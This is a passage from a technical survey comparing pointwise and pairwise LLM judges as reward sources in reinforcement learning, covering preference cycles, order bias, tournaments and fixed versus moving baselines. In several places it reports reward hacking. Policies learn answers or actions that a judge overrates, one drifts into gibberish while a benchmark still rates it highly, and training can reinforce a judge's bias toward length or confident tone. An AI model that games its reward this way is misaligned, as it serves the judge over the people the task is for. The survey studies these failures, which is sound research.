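The TrustJudge study by Wang and colleagues checked whether a judge's separate scores agree with its pairwise verdicts. With printed scores on a five-point scale, the two conflicted on 23 percent of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28 percent for GPT-4o. Using expected scores instead reduced the conflicts to 17 and 25.5 percent, but made almost no difference for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

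The more consistent scores were not much more accurate. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o's expected score was closer to a human-verified score than its printed score was in 50.3 percent of cases, which is about chance level. On a 100-point scale, this rose to 55.6 percent. A judge's scores can agree more often with its own comparisons even when both contain the same mistake.

In the JudgeMoE study, Liu and colleagues trained a small model to combine the scores of six judges. The model's rank correlation with human ratings averaged 0.26 when it received only printed scores, 0.31 with only expected scores, and 0.37 with both. The printed scores therefore carried information that the expected scores lost.

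The best scale varies by judge and dataset, so the researchers also tried choosing the scale and scoring method on separate validation data. This gave an average correlation of 0.187, compared with 0.149 for expected scores on a fixed 1–5 scale and 0.181 for expected scores on a fixed 1–10 scale. A trainer who wants finer scores therefore has to test the scale on the task at hand, and the gain may still be small.

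### How often judges prefer in circles

Pairwise judging can produce cycles, a failure specific to comparisons, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in the responses of 20 language models to the AlpacaEval instructions. They measured the judge's preference between two responses by the probability it gave to each one's label. They showed the judge each pair twice in each order and averaged the results. For each set of three models, they then counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences contradicted each other.

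With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) on 4 percent of instructions when at least one of the three models was clearly weaker than the next, though one such set reached 6 percent. When all three models were about equally good, the rate was 8.5 percent. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21 to 23 percent of instructions whichever models it compared, close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

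Counting cycles is a crude measure because it ignores how far each preference probability is from one half, so Xu and colleagues also measured how far the preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model's predictions. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.7 each, the model predicts that it will prefer A to C with probability 0.84. The average gap between prediction and observation was about twice as large for GPT-3.5-Turbo as for GPT-4-Turbo.

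A policy's sampled answers resemble those of the three equally good models more than those in the mixed sets. A group of eight answers contains 56 possible triples, so a rate of 8.5 percent would mean about five cycles per group. The damage should usually be mild, because each answer in a cycle of three beats one of the others and loses to the other, which leaves the three level instead of reversing their order. Cycles therefore leave a sibling win rate with less of the resolution that made comparison attractive.

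#### The effect of answer order

Many of these contradictions come from the order of the answers in the prompt. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96 percent of instructions had at least one comparison whose winner changed when the answers switched places. GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive to order, and its contradictions were more common on the instructions where order changed a winner. Some contradictions also occurred on instructions where order made no difference, so order cannot be the only cause.

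For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging both orders produced 17 to 44 percent fewer contradictions than choosing one order at random. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging produced slightly more. This was because the model's two order-driven verdicts often canceled out to a preference near one half, where a tiny difference decides which answer is preferred. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but more prone to cycles. Letting it declare ties increased both order sensitivity and cycles.

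Wang and colleagues later found that ties were behind most of the inconsistencies they measured. They followed the common rule of asking in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts differ. Under this rule, a judge may call A equal to B and B equal to C, yet prefer A to C. Their count includes such contradictions as well as true cycles:

| Judge | Sets of four answers with a contradiction, tie rule | Same, probabilities from both orders combined |
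|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% |

These percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones, because a set of four answers contains four triples, any of which can contain a contradiction. But they show that much of the inconsistency comes from how a trainer combines the two verdicts. Adding the judge's probabilities for each outcome (win, loss or tie) across both orders requires no extra calls, and it also raised GPT-4o's agreement with the human-checked verdicts from 78.7 to 81.5 percent.

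A newer judge can be less consistent than an older one. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contradicted itself on 45 percent of sets under the tie rule, more than twice the rate of the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics had weakened its ability to judge.

#### The choice of baseline

Xu and colleagues also used each of the 20 models in turn as the fixed baseline and ranked them all by their win rates against it. A fifth of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61 percent of the models held the same position in any two rankings. These figures count every change of position, even a one-place move between nearly equal models, so they don't show how large the moves were.

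This happened even though the averaged win rates contained no cycle among models. Two models could tie with each other and still have different win rates against a third. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, for example, each won half their comparisons with the other, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o won 68 percent and GPT-4-Turbo won 72 percent.

A single baseline already ranked finished models well, and comparing every model with every other improved the ranking slightly. After a correction for length, the rank correlation with votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models, rose from 0.950 to 0.964.

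### When comparison magnifies the wrong difference

Most of the tests above favor comparison, but studies of judge bias favor assessing each answer separately. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *The Comparative Trap* that judges' preferences for long answers and an authoritative tone grow stronger in pairwise judging. A judge that sees two texts side by side can easily base its verdict on a superficial difference. They had the judge analyze each answer separately before comparing them, which improved its verdicts on a benchmark where the worse answer is designed to look better.

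In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added distracting features that judges tend to like but that didn't make the answers better. This flipped about 35 percent of pairwise preferences, compared with 9 percent for absolute scores. By this measure, pairwise judging is much easier to mislead, although it separates answers better.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Suppose answer A deserves 8.9 and answer B 8.6, but the judge's bias toward a confident tone adds 0.4 to B's score. Rounded to whole numbers, both printed scores are 9, so training favors neither answer. A judge that compares the answers closely prefers B, 9.0 to 8.9, and training reinforces the worse answer. If the bias added only 0.1, the printed scores would still tie, but the comparison would correctly favor A.

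Comparing answers gives more weight to small differences between them, in style as well as quality. This helps when the most noticeable difference is in quality, such as the wrong discount on the restaurant notice, but hurts when the answers are about equally good and differ mainly in presentation. Such pairs should become more common during training as the policy's answers grow more alike in quality.

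Expected scores would also be 9.0 and 8.9 in this example, so they would expose the same bias. Pointwise judging may therefore resist distractions partly because its scores are coarse. A trainer who restores the decimals to avoid saturation could lose some of that resistance, although neither of the two bias studies establishes how much.

Using several judges offers only limited protection. Liu and colleagues found that the errors of their six judges had an average correlation of 0.78. If the judges are equally accurate, averaging all six removes only about 18 percent of the variance of a single judge's error. The judges share most of the remaining error, and a policy can exploit a shared mistake as easily as one made by a single judge.

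### From a fixed test to a policy that searches

A judge's accuracy on a test is an average over the answers in that test, and training changes which answers the judge scores. For example, a judge might be right about every kind of answer except one, which makes up a thousandth of the policy's output and always gets an undeserved top score. The judge would be 99.9 percent accurate on a test drawn from that output. If every update raised the odds of such an answer by 10 percent, these answers would make up just over half the policy's output after 73 updates.

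Yu found that a test can also miss the comparisons that matter at the start of training. In a second lander experiment, the craft had to land on the left half of the pad, and the judge's instructions stated this in plain words. Before training, the judge picked the left landing in 98 percent of left-right pairs. In all five training runs that followed, the craft crashed in every episode. An untrained lander nearly always crashes, so the judge was mostly comparing one crash with another. The descriptions it received left out the speeds that would have shown which craft had come closer to landing.

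Adding speeds and leg contact to the descriptions helped. In five new runs, 99 percent of the flights that did not crash finished on the left, but only 27 percent of all flights landed, against 92 percent when the simulator supplied the comparisons. The judge was still close to chance when comparing crashes of similar severity. A more useful test would have included answers from the untrained policy, in the proportions that training would produce.

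Repeating the test throughout training may still fail to reveal exploitation. In another of Yu's experiments, a model learned from comparisons to predict how good each action of a simulated running robot was, and its predictions alone determined the advantages. The policy improved faster than any of the alternatives for about 1.2 million steps and then got steadily worse, because it had found actions that the model overrated. Throughout the decline, the model's accuracy on pairs of situations stayed at about 67 percent.

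## Training experiments that compare sampled answers with each other

Testing a judge on fixed answers can show how often it picks the better of two, but not what a policy learns from many thousands of those picks. Since 2025, several groups have studied this by training policies with a reward that is higher when a judge prefers an answer to others sampled for the same prompt. Their methods differ mainly in how many comparisons they make.

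### From comparisons to rewards

The most thorough method compares every pair of sampled answers and uses each answer's win rate as its reward. For eight answers, this takes 28 judge calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

*Writing-Zero* uses bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO), which picks one sampled answer at random as the pivot and compares the others with it, so a group of eight answers needs only seven comparisons. An answer gets +1 if it beats the pivot and −1 if it loses. If the pivot is the third best of eight, the top two answers therefore get the same reward, as do the bottom five. Over many random pivots, each answer wins as often as it would if compared with all the others, so the reward is a noisier version of the one from comparing every pair.

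BRPO's filter for lopsided verdicts discards a group of 16 answers when about 13 or more verdicts agree. With a judge that ranked all 16 answers perfectly, the filter would discard roughly 40 percent of groups, those whose pivot ranked near the top or bottom, compared with at most about 2 percent for a judge that flipped a coin. The filter removes unhelpful pivots but keeps groups whose mixed verdicts are pure noise.

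A knockout tournament of eight answers also takes seven calls, since each comparison eliminates one answer. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer one point per win, so the champion scores 3, the runner-up 2, the losing semifinalists 1 each, and the four first-round losers 0. The second-best answer has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, in which case it scores 0, the same as the worst answer. Repeating the tournament with a new draw averages out this luck. *ArenaRL* (2026) uses a seeded knockout, which keeps the answers that look strongest apart in the early rounds but needs some estimate of their strength beforehand.

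In a second version of Tournament-GRPO, the judge reads four answers at once and picks the best two, so eight answers need only three calls. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) compare each answer with only one other.

| Method | Judge calls for eight answers |
|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 |
| Random pivot | 7, or 14 in both orders |
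| One opponent each | 4, or 8 in both orders |
| Knockout tournament | 7 per tournament |
| Best two of four | 3 per tournament |
| All pairs | 28, or 56 in both orders |
| All sets of three | 56 |

*Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, replaces pointwise scores with win rates because GRPO's normalization inflates tiny differences between the scores.

Win rates help only if the judge gets the close comparisons right. Suppose eight images are equally good and the judge decides every pair by a coin flip. Their win rates will still have a typical standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.33 when the judge ranks all eight consistently. Normalization removes this difference in spread, so the noise influences the update as much as a real ranking would.

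### A less accurate judge, a better writer

*Writing-Zero* trained Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with no instruction tuning, on writing prompts that were mostly in Chinese. The judge started from the same model. For each pair of texts, it wrote criteria, critiqued both texts and scored each from 0 to 10, but the policy's reward depended only on which score was higher. The control run used ordinary GRPO with a classic reward model.

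| Training | In-house test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Classic reward model, GRPO | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Pairwise judge, BRPO | 3.84 | 8.29 |

A separately trained reward model scored the in-house test, and its scores agreed well with human ratings. The in-house test and WritingBench, a public benchmark, have different winners because the policy trained on the classic reward model got the highest WritingBench score in the paper, even though it had begun to write gibberish early in the run.

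That policy also wrote texts 45 percent longer than those of the policy trained with the pairwise judge, with seven times as much commentary on how well they met the request. Yet its reward model agreed with human preferences more often than the pairwise judge did, at 65 and 63 percent against 58 and 55 percent on two in-house datasets. As the theorems on reward variance suggest, accuracy on fixed pairs poorly predicted how well each judge worked in training.

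It is hard to say how much of this is due to the format, because the pairwise judge also reasoned in writing, learned from far fewer preference pairs and was used with a different training algorithm. Any of these differences could have prevented the collapse.

The advantage was much smaller when training started from a model that could already write well. On the in-house test, the policy trained with pairwise judging scored 3.93 and the one trained with the classic reward model scored 3.69. Human evaluators compared the two policies on 166 prompts and preferred the pairwise one on 28, the other on 18 and neither on 120. If the policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly one time in five. In the same evaluation, the evaluators clearly preferred the pairwise policy to the model it started from, by 47 to 13.

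### The same judge in every format

Three other studies each used the same judge across several formats, which makes the comparison fairer. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write research reports, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria for each prompt in advance, and every format used the same criteria. In the pointwise controls, the judge gave either one overall score or a separate score for each criterion. One control, GDPO, normalizes the scores for each criterion separately before combining them.

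| Reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps | After 600 steps, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 32.1 | – | 14.1 |
| One overall score, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 | 30.5 |
| Score per criterion, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 | 24.2 |
| Score per criterion, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 | 33.5 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| Tournaments | 41.2 to 52.3 | 46.0 to 55.1 | 38.6 to 43.1 |

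The first two columns of scores come from the training judge and the last from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was not used in training. After 600 steps, the policy trained by comparing all pairs of answers scored higher than those trained with pointwise rewards. By 1,100 steps, GDPO had caught up, and the policy trained on one overall score had fallen back to its starting level.

The best tournament scored 4.4 points higher than GDPO, but it was the best of ten settings. The average over all ten was 51.8, only about a point above GDPO and all-pairs judging. The results also followed no obvious pattern across settings. Running three knockouts per group gave the best result at 600 steps and one of the worst at 1,100, and running four did the reverse. Yang and colleagues suggest that different tournaments suit different stages of training, but chance could explain the results equally well because each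 setting was trained only once.

The new judge's scores are better evidence for comparing the policies. It scored only four tournament policies, but all four beat every control. It also rated the policy trained on separate criteria with GRPO the worst of the trained policies, although the training judge had rated it the best of the pointwise ones at that stage. That policy had apparently learned some things that only its own judge rewarded. On the medical benchmark HealthBench-Professional, the order was similar but the gaps were small. The best pointwise policy scored 50.6, all-pairs judging 51.7 and the tournaments between 51.1 and 52.5.

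The number of judge calls was a poor guide to training time. A single knockout among eight reports needs one call fewer than scoring each report separately, but training with it took 60 hours, compared with an average of 11 for the pointwise methods. In a knockout, the judge has to read two long reports per call, and each round has to wait for the one before. Training with comparisons of all pairs took 89 hours.

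#### More comparisons for everyday prompts

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, also studied ordinary chat. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 prompts from real users, with an untrained copy of the same model as the judge. In every format, the judge scored each answer from 0 to 10. In the comparative formats, it saw one or two other answers to the same prompt alongside the answer it was scoring, and an answer's reward was its average score over all its comparisons. Unlike a count of wins, this reward reflects how far apart the scores are.

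| Format | Judge calls | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise | 8 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Random pivot | 14 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 56 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All sets of three | 56 | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

The last three columns show win rates in percent. GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval, and GPT-4.1 judged Arena-Hard. The call counts assume the judge sees each pair in both orders, as the paper describes, although the paper's table counts each pair once.

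Extra judgments helped mainly on the hard prompts. On those prompts, pointwise and pivot judging left the policy no better than before training, comparing all pairs raised its win rate by two points, and judging sets of three raised it by nearly four. On the other two tests, sets of three did slightly worse than pairs. On creative writing, the differences between formats were about as large as the margins of error.

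The experiment doesn't separate the effect of comparing answers from the effect of making more judge calls. The pointwise judge scored each answer once, while the judge that compared all pairs scored each answer 14 times. Averaging 14 pointwise scores per answer would also have broken ties and reduced noise, but Aggarwal and colleagues did not include that control.

Results from two ready-made pointwise reward models make the case for comparison look even weaker. Training with Skywork-Reward-V2 gave 43.0 percent on AlpacaEval, nearly as much as comparing all pairs. Training with Athene gave 15.8 percent on creative writing, slightly more than any format in the table. But both did worse than all-pairs judging on the hard prompts, with 6.0 and 4.3 percent.

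#### Choosing the criteria after seeing both answers

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, kept the number of judge calls closer to equal. Their judge, Qwen3-235B used without further training, compared each answer with a randomly chosen pivot answer. It listed the differences, then wrote weighted criteria for them and marked each criterion from −2 to +2. The reward was the weighted average of these marks, plus a bonus or penalty for requirements that can be checked directly, such as a word limit. In the pointwise version, the judge followed the same general principles but scored each answer on its own.

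With the rest of the training unchanged, the pairwise version averaged 71.3 across five public benchmarks, the pointwise version 69.4 and a classic reward model 68.4. Comparing answers with a pivot takes at most about twice as many calls as scoring them separately, so the gain probably comes less from the extra calls than from showing the judge two answers together. It can then choose criteria on which they differ.

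The gain was uneven, however. Half of the difference between pairwise and pointwise judging came from JudgeMark-v2, a test of how well a model judges writing, where the score rose from 49.4 to 54.4. On IFScale, a test of following many instructions at once, the score rose from 56.2 to 59.0. The score on IFEval, a simpler test of instruction following, hardly changed, and the score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, fell slightly.

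### Rewarding variety as well

Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, which is a particular problem when users want variety. Cao and colleagues added a reward for variety to pairwise judging and tested it on role-playing, with three small policies of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and if the verdict changed, training ignored both answers. Training also reduced a winner's reward in proportion to its length relative to the shortest winner in the group.

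For the variety bonus, a separate model turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. Answers whose vectors were farther from their subgroup's average received a larger bonus. The control was GRPO with a judge that scored each answer with a whole number from 0 to 5.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter policy | Style, out of 5 | Content, out of 5 | Distinct kinds of answer per prompt |
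|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.3 |
| Separate scores | 4.88 | 2.51 | 2.0 |
| Pairwise, no bonus | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.8 |
| Pairwise and bonus | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.3 |
| Separate scores and bonus | 4.22 | 2.72 | 7.7 |

Comparing answers slightly improved the style score but did not increase variety, which came from the bonus. When the bonus was combined with separate scores, the answers became extremely varied and often fell out of character. Ties are probably the reason. When several answers all score 5, the bonus is the only difference between them, and normalization inflates it. In the pairwise version, every pair that counts has a winner and a loser, so there is always a substantial difference in reward besides the bonus.

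The content score came from a judge told to ignore style and consider whether the answer made sense. All the trained policies in the table scored lower on content than the starting policy, though most neared the maximum for style. The results also varied with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, the full method beat separate scores on the average of the role-playing measures, 4.21 to 3.97, but at 0.6 billion it scored lower, 4.05 to 4.15.

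The sample answers suggest that the judge rewarded showy answers. When asked to play an emperor and say which behavior is immoral, the policy trained on separate scores answered in a sentence or two. The policy trained with comparisons and the bonus wrote long speeches, one of which repeats two sentences word for word. The length penalty could not prevent the long speeches because it compares the lengths of winning answers only with each other, so it stays the same if all the answers to a prompt grow longer together.

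### Pointwise judges that keep up

Comparisons between answers can also be used earlier, to train the judge. Song and colleagues trained a pointwise judge this way on about 21,000 pairs of answers with known human preferences. The judge scored each answer in a pair four times without seeing the other. In the main version of the method, each score for the preferred answer earned a reward if it was higher than the rejected answer's average score, and each score for the rejected answer earned a reward if it was lower than the preferred answer's average. After training, the judge scores answers individually, on a scale it learned from these comparisons.

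They then used a judge of this type with 32 billion parameters to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions from many academic subjects. The policy's accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 47.9 to 54.0 percent. Training with RRM, a pairwise judge that compared every answer with four others from the same group, gave lower accuracy. For each group of eight answers, RRM needed 32 calls and the pointwise judge needed eight.

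The pointwise judge also beat a second pairwise judge, RM-R1, when the pointwise judge scored each answer four times and the scores were averaged. This brought accuracy to 56.6 percent, but the judge no longer needed fewer calls than pairwise judging. When it scored each answer once, it took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for RM-R1. *CE-RM* (2026) also reports that a well-trained pointwise judge can match or beat pairwise ones at providing training rewards.

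These results seem to contradict the earlier ones, but the experiments differ in several ways, including how the judge was trained. Aggarwal and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues all used general-purpose models that had not been trained to score consistently across answers. Comparison helps such judges most because it gives them a standard they otherwise lack. When Song and colleagues trained a pairwise and a pointwise judge from the same model on the same pairs, the two were almost equally accurate on fixed answers, averaging 77.7 and 77.1 percent respectively over two benchmarks.

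Their policy experiment was less controlled, because the other judges were trained on different data. RRM's training set was about twenty times as large as the pointwise judge's, so the pointwise judge's better result did not come from having more examples. Its examples may have been better, though, since Song and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear human preference.

Training a judge does not always help, though. In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained pointwise judges for mathematics and used them to train Qwen3-1.7B. An untrained judge with 32 billion parameters raised the policy's average on five competitions from 35.2 to 41.9 percent. Training that judge on the policy's own answers raised the result to 43.4 percent, but training it on answers from other models gave 41.1 and 40.4 percent, both lower than with the untrained judge. A judge as small as the policy gained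 nothing from training, even on the policy's own answers.

The task probably matters as well. An exam answer is right or wrong regardless of the other sampled answers, so a judge that can solve the problem has little need to compare it with another. A research report or a story has no such fixed standard. The best results for pointwise judges come from questions with correct answers, and most of the results for comparison come from open-ended writing, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

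Song and colleagues found that their judge gave equal scores to 8.2 percent of benchmark pairs when it scored each answer once, 2.3 percent when it averaged two scores per answer and 0.5 percent when it averaged eight. With the same number of calls, a pointwise judge may therefore gain some of the apparent advantage of comparing answers.

### Who decides whether the policy improved?

Sibling win rates always average one half, and the average tournament score is also fixed because every tournament has the same total number of points. Neither average can show whether training is working, so anyone who trains on sibling comparisons needs an outside measure of progress. Yang and colleagues used a benchmark, and used the training reward only to check that the software was running properly. *Writing-Zero* tracked its policy with a separate reward model.

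Most of the gains reported for training on comparisons between sampled answers are measured by another language model. In the main results of Yang and colleagues, that model is also the training judge. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use different judges, but they also compare answers side by side, so they test the policy on the same kind of comparison it was trained to win. If pairwise judges give too much weight to a confident tone, as studies of judge bias suggest, training and evaluation will share that bias.

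Results that depend less on a judge's taste are fewer and more modest. The human evaluation in *Writing-Zero* found no clear difference between the pairwise policy and the one trained on a classic reward model when both started from a model that already wrote well. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, pairwise judging beat pointwise judging by 0.3, 2.8 and 1.9 points on the three benchmarks with fixed rules or known answers. On the exam questions used by Song and colleagues, the pointwise judge did at least as well as the pairwise judges.

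Even an outside measure can fail badly. In *Writing-Zero*, choosing a policy by WritingBench alone would have meant choosing the one that wrote gibberish.

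## Training experiments that compare against a baseline answer

When a judge compares sampled answers only with each other, their average reward stays at one half even if the policy improves. When the judge compares them with a baseline answer from outside the group, the average reward can rise as the policy improves. However, the mathematics implies that this reward will flatten once the policy wins nearly every comparison.

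### One judge, three kinds of opponent

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues used the same judge to compare answers against several alternatives. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 7,500 prompts, sampling eight answers to each. The judge was trained on 40,500 human preferences with written explanations, and reasoned in writing before choosing the better of two answers. One version of the reward was the probability that the judge preferred an answer to the current policy's most likely answer. Another counted how many of the other sampled answers to the same prompt it beat. The last counted its wins over eight baseline answers that the starting policy had generated before training.

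| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, 3B judge | AlpacaEval 2.0, 8B judge | Arena-Hard 2.0, 3B judge | Arena-Hard 2.0, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 27.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Classic reward model | 30.5 | 33.2 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Probability of beating the policy's likeliest answer | 31.4 | 35.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Wins over siblings | 36.4 | 38.7 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Wins over siblings, eight votes and cycle repair | 37.8 | 40.0 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
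| Wins over eight fixed baselines | 35.8 | 39.4 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| Wins over eight fixed baselines, eight votes | 37.5 | 41.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |

These are percentage win rates against answers from GPT-4-Turbo, with GPT-5 deciding the winner. On AlpacaEval, counting wins over several opponents beat the single-opponent probability by about 3 to 5 points. Counting wins also did better on math problems with known answers. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 38.8 percent to 41.2 percent with the probability reward, 46.4 percent with sibling wins and 47.8 percent with fixed baselines.

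Wang and colleagues blame the judge's written reasoning, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 or 1. Comparing an answer with one opponent then gives little more than a win or a loss, while comparing it with eight allows nine different rewards. But two of their controls suggest that the small number of possible rewards is only part of the explanation. Removing the reasoning, which should restore intermediate probabilities, raised the AlpacaEval result by 1.0 point with the small judge and lowered it by 0.7 points with the large one. Averaging the probabilities from several rounds of reasoning, with as many judge calls as the counting methods used, gave only 30.1 percent with the small judge.

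A majority vote over repeated comparisons with the same opponent gave 32.8 percent, still well below the counting methods. The variety of opponents therefore seems to matter more than the number of calls, probably because a group of opponents is more likely to include some near the policy's level.

The votes in the table are majority votes over eight judgments of each pair. Voting added 1.3 to 1.9 points on AlpacaEval for policies that reasoned before answering. For policies that answered directly, voting with the large judge changed the result by only +0.2 points with siblings and −0.4 with fixed baselines.

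Using more fixed baselines also helped, but eight or sixteen gave most of the gain, and at 256 the results leveled off or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues suspect that 256 answers from one model include many near-duplicates. That would explain a plateau but not a decline, since duplicates leave an answer's share of wins roughly unchanged.

A simpler explanation for a decline could be that the reward for wins makes the reward for using the required format almost irrelevant. The policy earned 1 point for using the format and 0.1 for each win, so eight baselines can add at most 0.8 points, while 256 can add up to 25.6 if the value of a win stays the same. In a separate test with siblings, performance fell when each win was worth more than 1 point, or 7 points in total.

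In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, using fixed baselines took more judge calls than comparing answers in the same group with each other, although they present fixed baselines as the more efficient method. Judging eight answers against eight baselines takes 64 comparisons, while judging every pair of the eight answers takes 28. With eight baselines, their method needs fewer comparisons only when a group has more than 17 answers. The run with fixed baselines still finished sooner, in 10.6 hours compared with 13.2.

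### Turning a cycle into a ranking

Comparing sibling answers with each other can produce cycles. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair of three answers and prefers A to B by 7 votes to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. Each answer wins one of its two pairs, so all three earn the same reward.

Wang and colleagues break such ties with the Kemeny rule from voting theory, which selects the ranking that agrees with the most votes. Here the order A, B, C agrees with 16 of the 24 votes, and the best alternative agrees with 14. Checking every ranking takes too long for large groups, so they use a shortcut that accepts the most lopsided result first, A over B, then B over C, and discards C over A because that would complete the cycle. An answer's reward is proportional to the number of answers ranked below it, which gives A two points, B one and C none before scaling.

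Leaving out this repair lowered the AlpacaEval result by 0.6 points with the small judge and 1.9 with the large one. The table's voting results for siblings include the repair. If the test without the repair also used eight votes, voting alone did not help the large judge, because it gave 38.1 (40.0 minus 1.9), slightly less than the 38.7 reached with neither voting nor the repair.

The repair restores the size of the signal but cannot add information. Even if the judge decides every pair by coin flip, the repair produces a complete ranking with the same spread of rewards as a perfect judge would give. Fixed baselines don't need this repair because answers to the same prompt are never compared with each other.

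### Does a moving baseline spoil the objective?

Wang and colleagues argue that baselines should come from a fixed model. If the current policy writes them, they say, every update also strengthens the opposition, so an answer's reward can fall although its quality has not changed. They express this by splitting the gradient of the average reward into two parts:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r\big]$$

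The first part makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The second, which they call baseline drift, exists only if the baselines depend on the policy. They conclude that drift keeps shifting the training target and makes training less stable.

However, GRPO never computes the second part. The two parts together would cancel out, as with sibling win rates, and self-play can learn only because training follows the first part alone.

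A falling reward is also less of a problem than it sounds. If two sibling responses have Bradley–Terry strengths of 1 and 0, they beat a baseline of strength 0 with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.50. If the baseline improves to 1, the probabilities fall to 0.50 and 0.27. Both drop by 0.23, and GRPO removes any change that the siblings share. An outdated baseline does more damage because it shrinks the gap between the siblings' win probabilities. The case for a fixed baseline is stronger when the judge's preferences are intransitive, because a new baseline can then reverse the order of the siblings.

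*RRC* gives a proof for its claim but reports no training run in which the current policy supplies the eight baselines. The sibling reward is the closest test, because siblings improve with the policy. Without voting, it scored 0.6 points higher than fixed baselines on AlpacaEval with the small judge and 0.7 points lower with the large one. Fixed baselines scored one to two points higher on Arena-Hard. These results are modest evidence for fixed baselines, and they give no sign that comparing against answers that improve with the policy made training unstable.

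The runs also may not have lasted long enough to show the weakness of fixed baselines. On AlpacaEval, the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 27.4 percent to between 39.4 and 41.3 percent. As a rough estimate under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies beating the starting policy about 63 to 65 percent of the time. At that level the slope of the reward is about 0.23, close to its maximum of 0.25. The improvement may have been larger when measured by the training judge than by GPT-5, but *RRC* reports no win rate against the baselines during training. Wang and colleagues also selected the best checkpoint on validation prompts, which would hide a later stall.

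The summarization experiment by Munos and colleagues went further, with a policy that beat its fixed opponent 94 percent of the time. Self-play produced a clearly stronger policy. The two studies fit the prediction that a fixed baseline does little harm until the policy has surpassed it. But no experiment in this section isolates the point at which the policy overtakes its baseline. A proper test would use the same judge in two runs, replace the baselines in only one run once the policy won most comparisons, and grade both runs with a gold measure.

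### Renewed opponents in other kinds of training

The random sibling that Aggarwal and colleagues used as a pivot is in effect a renewed baseline, because it always comes from the current policy. Experiments that deliberately test renewal are easier to find in games. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) trained players of a card game against the current policy, earlier checkpoints or a fixed strategy. The current policy was the best training opponent for both learning algorithms. With one algorithm, players trained against the current policy won 90.1, 64.8 and 43.5 percent of games in three evaluations, compared with 88.7, 61.6 and 40.6 percent for those trained against checkpoints. The paper's explanation is that the current policy is a weak opponent early in training and a strong one later.

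As a compromise, *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) draws a frozen opponent for each game from a pool of past policies, favoring the latest. This addresses the worry about a moving objective that Wang and colleagues raise. But the rules determine the winner in both games, so training against a stronger opponent cannot reward a player for fooling a judge.

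For language-model training, there are only related cases. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) trains a model, without a judge, to tell human-written answers from those of its latest version. As the two kinds of answer become alike, comparing them stops providing a training signal, so the method adds a comparison with the model's original answers, which stay fixed and still provide one.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) computes rewards from the ratio between two models' probabilities. Replacing the fixed starting model in that ratio with the current policy raised average accuracy from 15.2 to 16.7 percent for one small model and from 3.8 to 4.8 percent for another. *EvoRS* (2026) revises the whole reward system during training on open-ended tasks, because a reward can become less informative as the policy adapts to it. Its control experiments indicate that the gains come from this continual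 revision, but they test much more than the choice of a baseline answer.

### Starting with a stronger opponent

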